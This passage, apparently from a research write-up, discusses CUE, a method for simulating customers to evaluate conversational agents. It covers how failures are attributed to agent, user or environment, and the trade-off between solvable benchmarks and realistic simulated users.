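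When both the person's episode and the simulated one fail, the researchers compare whether the agent, the user or the environment was at fault. They also compare the types of agent error and the overall share of failures that users caused. CUE's simulated customers made fewer errors than those of other persona-based methods, and came closer to reproducing the agent's successes and failures with people. The methods that produced the most human-like messages often did not best reproduce these outcomes. These results call for some caution because each persona comes from a finished conversation and may contain clues about how it ended, which the training reduces but can't rule out.

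To keep tasks solvable, a benchmark designer wants the simulated customer to cause no failures, but such a simulator would be unrealistic by CUE's measure, which compares the share of failures it causes with the share people cause. A simulator that misread its brief as the participants did would match the recorded data more closely without being any more like a real customer.
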